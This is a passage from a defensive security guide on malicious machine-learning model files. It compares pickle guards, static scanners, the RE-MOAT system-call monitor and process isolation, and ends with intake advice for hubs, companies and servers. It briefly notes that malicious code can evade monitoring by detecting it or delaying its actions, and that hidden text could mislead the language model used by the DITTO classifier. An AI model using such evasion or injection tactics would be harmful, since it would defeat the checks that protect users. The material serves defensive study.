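Libraries read tensors with native code, which is compiled from languages such as C++ and manages memory directly. If a file contains a false size, faulty native code may write past the end of the memory allocated for the data. An attacker can build a file that uses this to take control of the program. The memory flaws in weights-only loading were of this kind, and Cherny reported another in April 2026. The only fix is a corrected version of the library.

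A false size can also exhaust the computer's memory. GitLab describes a Keras archive of a few hundred kilobytes whose weights are declared as a table of 50 million rows and 50 million columns. At four bytes per number, the table would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Keras tried to allocate it without checking the size, and the operating system stopped the process. Version 3.15.0 fixed this problem in `load_model`.

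### Code that is already in the process

Once any of these attacks runs Python code, it can undo the pickle guard, as it could any other monkey-patch. This helps the attacker mainly if the program later loads other malicious files.

Some attacks can switch off a protection before they have full control. In the second Keras flaw in the table, the model called a Keras function that turned safe mode off, then loaded a layer that safe mode would have refused. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) cites this flaw as a reason to watch a model from outside the framework that runs it.

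### MOAT: watching what the process does

The MOAT method examines an attack's effects on the computer rather than how the attack is written. A process has to make a system call to the operating system to open a file, contact a server or start another program. An ordinary model makes few kinds of system call, and they depend on what it is doing. For example, loading a model from disk requires reading its file but not contacting a remote server.

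MOAT therefore has a separate allowlist for each framework and each phase of a model's use. The design covers loading, inference and training. The working version, RE-MOAT, has lists for loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras and for inference in TensorFlow, so nobody has yet tested the idea on training. It runs on Linux and checks a model like this:

1. A control program imports the framework and completes its setup, so that the system calls this causes don't count against the model.
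2. It sends a signal and then calls the framework's loading or inference function.
3. A tracer in another process pauses the program at every system call and translates the call and its arguments into an action. Reading `model.pt` and reading the computer's password file count as different actions.
4. The tracer compares the action with the allowlist and records anything that isn't on it.
5. A second signal ends the check.

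To make the lists, the researchers ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and reviewed each new action assuming the model was hostile. Each list has 4 to 21 entries. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add a framework in one or two working days.

In the first of three tests of RE-MOAT, Digregorio and colleagues ran 31 demonstration attacks made from eight known flaws, TensorAbuse and the `TFSMLayer` problem, which was not yet public. They used vulnerable versions or turned off the frameworks' own protections. RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks without rules for any particular flaw. The attacks had effects that it watches for, such as stealing a login key or contacting the attacker's server. Code that only changed the answers of another model in the same process might cause no unusual system call.

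For the second test, the researchers collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025 and left out those that needed extra libraries. RE-MOAT loaded the remaining 77,974 and flagged 23. The researchers inspected those 23 by hand and confirmed that all were malicious. They did not inspect the others, so the test doesn't measure how many malicious models RE-MOAT missed. The test also covered only loading, so it would have missed an attack that runs only during inference.

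The third test used the collection of models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for PickleBall, which held 334 models after some corrections. The researchers report no false positives and no false negatives, but that result depends on what they count as malicious. Their threat model concerns attacks that compromise the computer, so they relabelled 21 of the 80 malicious models as harmless. Eighteen of these only used `eval` to print a message or do something similar. One contained a syntax error, one prepared harmful code without running it, and one tried to run a script that wasn't there.

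| Tool | Original labels: harmless models flagged (of 254) | Original labels: malicious models missed (of 80) | New labels: harmless models flagged (of 275) | New labels: malicious models missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.7 | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |

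With the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 26% of the malicious models. The relabelling is defensible if the labels are meant to record whether a file did damage during the test. But a model file that prints a greeting through `eval` could have contained any other code instead, and many teams would want to refuse such a file. The new labels also give the other tools a false positive whenever they refuse one.

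On a laptop without a graphics processor, setup took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds and tracing added at most 3.2 seconds. That is acceptable for checking a model before use, but for continuous monitoring the researchers recommend a faster tracing method inside the Linux kernel. RE-MOAT records what it finds but does not block it, so a malicious model still runs. The check therefore belongs on a machine that holds no sensitive data.

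Malicious code may also detect monitoring and withhold its harmful actions, or delay them until a certain date. RE-MOAT has no defence against either tactic, though no model files were known to have tried them. A framework update could also cause false positives by introducing new harmless actions. Each model needs a compatible framework version and all its libraries, or it will fail before it does anything worth observing.

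### Isolating the process

A program can limit the damage from all of these attacks by running the model in a separate process with few permissions. Separation alone gives little protection, because a child process normally runs under the same user account as its parent and can read the same files. The operating system has to remove the child's permissions, and code inside the process can't restore them by replacing a Python function.

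A typical arrangement has a main program and a worker. The worker runs under its own user account, usually in a container or virtual machine, and can read the model's folder but not write to it. It has no network connection and a fixed memory limit, and it doesn't inherit the main program's environment variables, which often contain passwords. The worker imports the framework, installs the pickle guard and loads the model. It also runs inference itself, because returning the loaded model to the main program would let a delayed attack run there.

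With these limits, a Keras file that links to private data exposes none, because the worker has no private data to read. A file that specifies petabytes of memory stops only the worker. Repository code can still run, but it cannot send data out because it has no network access.

The two processes need a safe way to exchange data. If the worker replies with a pickle, an attacker who controls the worker can send one that runs code in the main program. Python's `multiprocessing.Queue` and process pools return results as pickles. The `send_bytes` and `recv_bytes` methods of a `multiprocessing` connection carry raw bytes instead, so the main program can check their length and read them as plain numbers.

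Linux offers several ways to restrict the worker. A filter called seccomp can block whole system calls, such as those that open network connections, but it can't easily permit one file and refuse another. File permissions or a kernel security module can control access to individual files. A container shares the kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Access to a graphics processor somewhat weakens the isolation of either one, because the worker then has to communicate with a large and complicated driver.

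Isolation doesn't protect the data the worker needs. A malicious model can read every input it receives and control every output it returns. If one worker serves several customers, the model may also store one customer's input and include it in a reply to another. A service that runs models from strangers should therefore give each customer a separate worker and start a new one whenever the model changes.

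## Choosing between a scanner, a guard and both

A static scanner with a denylist lets some malicious models through, while a runtime guard with an allowlist refuses many harmless ones. Which mistake matters more depends on who loads the models, how many there are, and which libraries they come from.

### The PickleBall comparison

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, PyTorch's weights-only loading, ModelTracer and their own PickleBall on the same 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. ModelTracer is a research tool that loads a model as a trial and records what it does. It raises an alert if the load starts another program, uses the network or changes a file's permissions.

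| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

ModelScan missed models mainly because its denylist had gaps and because some harmful content arrived only during loading. ModelTracer missed more because it checks for only four system calls. These don't include file reads or writes, so it raises no alert when a model overwrites the victim's files. It also misses the "malicious" models that only print a message.

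Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it checks a model by loading it, which runs the attack if the file is malicious. They considered this unsafe to do on their own computer.

Weights-only loading and PickleBall stopped all 84 because every one of those files needed a callable outside their lists.

The PickleBall paper's table lists 16 false positives for ModelScan, but its text reports none. The table is almost certainly right, since Digregorio and colleagues later ran ModelScan on the same collection and also got 16, as did Ali and Case (2026) in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Ali and Case traced all 16 to `getattr`, which is on ModelScan's denylist but is common in harmless models.

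### Limits of the comparison

Kellas and colleagues took the 252 harmless models from 16 libraries of the kind PickleBall was designed for. Ten models from the Chinese research institute BAAI are counted twice because they appear under two libraries. Both guards accepted all ten, so the double counting makes the refusal rates look slightly lower.

Earlier detection tools, including ModelTracer, had already found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, so the test leaves out models that no tool had ever caught. The researchers wrote the other two malicious models to get past scanners, not allowlists.

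The result of no misses in 84 could also be partly due to chance. A guard with a true miss rate of 3.5% would still have about a 5% chance of missing none (0.965^84 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a miss rate of about 3.5%, even for malicious models of the same kind. It doesn't provide an estimate for attacks written to defeat allowlists, such as those that Pradhan and colleagues reported in July 2026.

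ModelScan did much worse on newer attacks. Ali and Case's ModelShield loads and runs a model in isolation and compares its system calls with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41 (29%), picklescan 23 and Fickling 33. ModelAudit, another static scanner, detected 38. Missing denylist entries caused many of the failures, as did files that the scanners couldn't open, such as compressed joblib files. Since the test includes only malicious models that ModelShield found, it can't show how many ModelShield misses.

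Published results for Fickling differ so much that they are hard to use. On nearly the same files, Digregorio and colleagues report that it missed no malicious models and refused 96 harmless ones, while Ali and Case report that it missed 82 malicious models and flagged all 252 harmless ones. The teams used different versions of Fickling and may have run different parts of it. The first result probably came from an allowlist. In the second test, Fickling couldn't read PyTorch archives, so it failed to analyse many files rather than misjudging them. Anyone considering Fickling should test the exact function they plan to call.

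A scanner's false positive rate also depends on how a team treats failed scans. Qin and colleagues ran ModelScan on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, and it completed 833 of the 1,051 scans. In those 833, it missed 8.4% of the malicious models and flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones, which implies that it flagged about 37 harmless models and failed to scan another 209. A team that rejected every model whose scan failed, as it should, would have turned away about 26% of the harmless models, a larger share than PickleBall refused in its own test. The collection included 685 of the files because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for them, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary downloads.

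### An example with 10,000 models

Suppose a company receives 10,000 models, 10 of them malicious, and the error rates from the PickleBall comparison apply. ModelScan would flag about 634 of the 9,990 harmless models (9,990 × 16/252).

| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 10) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | About 1 | 634 |
| ModelTracer | About 5 | 0 |
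| Weights-only loading | 0 | 3,766 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 2,022 |

ModelScan would raise about 643 alerts, of which 9 would be correct. Even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when so few models are malicious.

A rate of ten malicious models per 10,000 is probably too high for Hugging Face as a whole. Ali and Case found about four per 10,000, and Digregorio and colleagues found about three. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that a detection system deployed at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or just over one per 10,000. Each figure includes only the models that the study's tool could detect.

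Ali and Case also ran a test similar to this example, using ModelScan, picklescan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 real models. Together, the four scanners flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious and 557 as false alarms, not far from the 634 above. The number of misses is less certain. If ModelScan detects only 29% of malicious models, as it did with the newer attacks, it would miss about 7 of the 10 instead of 1.

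The overall refusal rate depends heavily on which libraries the models come from. Multiplying each library's share of the models by its refusal rate and adding the results gives an estimate of the overall rate. The table shows this estimate for five mixes of the same 9,990 harmless models.

| Source of the harmless models | Refused by weights-only loading | Refused by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|
| sentence_transformers only | 0 | 0 |
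| All 16 libraries in equal numbers | 2,498 | 1,226 |
| The mix in the PickleBall study | 3,766 | 2,022 |
| Half sentence_transformers, half YOLOv11 | 4,995 | 3,526 |
| YOLOv11 only | 9,990 | 7,052 |

Scanner alerts also cluster in certain libraries. According to Qin and colleagues, most of the harmless models Hugging Face labels "unsafe" are YOLO models that use `getattr`.

If translating inconsistent module names cured the 44 refusals they caused, PickleBall would refuse about 278 models in the study's mix instead of 2,022.

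### What else separates the methods

The choice depends on more than error rates. The table also includes trial loading, as in ModelTracer and ModelShield, because it can catch attacks that a scanner misses and requires no change to the program that will use the model.

| | Static scanner | Trial load | Runtime guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before anyone loads the file | Before use, on an isolated machine | During the real load |
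| Formats | Those its developers have added | Any that the test machine can load | Mostly pickle |
| Who must act | Whoever stores or receives the file | A team that maintains the test machine | The developers of each loading program |
| If nobody updates it | It misses new attacks without warning | Newer models may fail to run, which hides an attack | It refuses new harmless models, and new loading functions may bypass it |
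| Evidence for investigators | The suspicious imports and their location | Commands, files and network addresses | The refused name and the code that started the load |

Speed is rarely the deciding factor in choosing a scanner, a guard or both. ModelScan took an average of 0.16 seconds per model on Qin and colleagues' laptop, and a median of 2.3 seconds on the virtual machines that Ali and Case used. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds, and one copy could check about 4,856 models a day. PickleBall adds less than a millisecond to a typical load.

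Guards, scanners and trial loads differ in how much they reveal to an investigator about what the attacker was after. A guard stops at the first forbidden name, so its log may show little more than an attempt to import `os.system`, and the team should keep a copy of the refused file. picklescan and ModelScan list every suspicious import they find but not how the file uses it. A trial load can show much more. When ModelShield caught a model opening a reverse shell, it recorded the address of the attacker's server. Ali and Case reported the address to Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the server and took action.

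A trial load that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall collection but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of those 37 ran without doing anything harmful. Others needed Windows or a package that the test machine lacked, and a few were broken.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to explain suspicious imports without running them. It uses the real library to find the pickle, simulates the dangerous instructions, and gives the relevant steps to a language model to judge. It detected all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but with a different language model it missed 24 of the malicious models. An attacker might also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO is therefore better suited to helping a reviewer sort alerts than to approving models by itself.

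In the PickleBall comparison, adding a guard to ModelScan would have stopped the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed. Adding ModelScan to weights-only loading would have caught no more malicious models, and together they would have flagged or refused between 95 and 111 harmless ones, depending on how much their false positives overlapped. A scanner is still useful alongside a guard because it works earlier, can cover other formats, and may catch a file that someone later loads through an unguarded function. But a team that controls the loading program and has time for only one should start with the guard.

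### Converting to SafeTensors in an isolated process

Converting a pickle to SafeTensors removes the need to check its imports at every later load. The conversion still has to read the pickle, so it should run in an isolated process that can write to only one folder.

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("old.pt", weights_only=True)
save_file(weights, "weights.safetensors")
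```

This works if the file holds a state dict of ordinary tensors. If it holds a complete model, someone first has to extract the state dict inside the isolated process. `save_file` rejects tensors that share memory, but `save_model` from the same package handles them.

The process should end after each model, because a malicious file could otherwise alter the weights of the next one. If the team had to turn off weights-only loading, it should also check that the converted model reproduces the publisher's test results. The team should then remove the pickle from its store so that no program keeps loading it.

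### A model hub

A hub can't install a guard in its users' programs, so it has to rely on checks before download. The first measure is to hold back each upload until its scans finish, which seems worth a delay of a few minutes. Ali and Case describe a reverse-shell model that had 108 downloads over three days, during which none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it. Another malicious model had 126 downloads by the time ModelShield detected it, within an hour of upload.

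Next, the hub should run several scanners and show a failed scan as a failure. Simple consistency checks, such as checking file size, also help. The reverse-shell model was presented as a language model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes.

The third measure is to test-load every file in a format that can run code. The fourth is to convert models to SafeTensors automatically and offer the converted version as the default download. The conversion process must not have a key that lets it change other people's repositories.

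Hugging Face should have people review its most serious alerts before displaying them. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 recent files with Hugging Face scan results. The site had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers found all 21 "unsafe" files harmless, and that is few enough files to review by hand. If a third of files carry a warning, users will probably learn to ignore warnings.

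A hub that accepts only SafeTensors weights can skip the pickle scan and the trial load, but it still has to check any Python code and configuration files in the repository. A small hub with nobody to maintain a test machine could also skip the trial load if it publishes only the converted files.

### A company's intake pipeline

A company can decide which files enter its own store and how its programs load them. It can therefore use both methods, in this order:

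1. Download the SafeTensors version if the publisher offers one, and record the exact revision.
2. Scan everything that arrives, and send alerts and failed scans to a reviewer.
3. Convert the remaining pickles in an isolated process with weights-only loading on.
4. Review the names that the other pickles need. Approve a pickle only for programs that load it under a guard.
5. Record a hash of each approved file, and let the company's programs download models only from the store.

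Most of the work is in the second and fourth steps. Reviewing the 634 false alarms in the example would take about 160 hours at 15 minutes each. An allowlist produces more refusals, 3,766, but many have the same cause, so the reviewer can work through imported names instead of files. According to Trail of Bits, once a team adds a harmless model's imports to Fickling's allowlist, the model will pass the pipeline in future.

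The company can skip scanning pickles it converts with weights-only loading, provided the original files never leave the isolated process. Scanning them would then mainly provide evidence of attempted attacks. The company can leave guards out of its other programs only if the store contains no pickles and employees cannot bring them in any other way. Few companies could be sure of the second condition.

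### A researcher's notebook

A researcher may try a dozen new models in a week on a laptop that also holds passwords and unpublished data. Nobody else will review the files, so the researcher's own security measures have to be quick.

The researcher should first look for a SafeTensors version of the model, then keep PyTorch up to date and leave weights-only loading on. If the notebook also uses joblib or ordinary pickle files, its first cell should start an enforcing hook before any other imports. These steps take a few minutes to set up and then need little attention.

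If a guard refuses a model, the next step is to run a scanner and read the list of imports. If they show an obvious attack, the researcher can reject the model. If they look harmless but unfamiliar, the researcher can convert the model in a temporary virtual machine or a hosted notebook that isn't signed in to anything. Loading the model on the laptop with `weights_only=False` is quicker, but it gives any code in the file access to everything the researcher can open.

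Someone who works mainly with YOLOv11 will have the model refused every time, so the temporary machine should come first for them. The scanner is the easiest measure to leave out. It adds little for someone who loads only SafeTensors files, or only PyTorch files that pass weights-only loading. Leaving out the guard makes sense only if the whole notebook already runs on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

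### A production server

A production server usually loads a few models that someone has already tested, and refusing to load one can interrupt the service. Checks that might reject a model should therefore run before deployment wherever possible.

The first measure is to compare each file's hash with the one recorded when the company approved the model, which detects a swapped file in any format. The second is to store the weights as SafeTensors. If a model must stay a pickle, the server needs a guard with a list made for that model. A PickleBall policy fits well because the server's developers know which class to expect and can test the policy in advance. The team should test every model under the guard before each release.

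The fourth measure is to run the model in a separate process with few permissions. This is the lowest priority for models that the company trained or converted itself, but the highest for a server that accepts uploads from customers, because no list of imports covers every attack that an uploaded file could contain.

The server doesn't need to scan files at startup if the hashes match. Such a scan could cause an outage, because an updated denylist may flag a harmless model that loaded the day before. It is better to rescan the company's store whenever the scanner is updated and have a person look at any new alert. The server doesn't need a pickle guard if it loads only SafeTensors files and tests confirm that none of its libraries loads a pickle along with them. It doesn't need the separate process if, in addition, the models come with no code from outside the company and the server needs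 no access to sensitive data.
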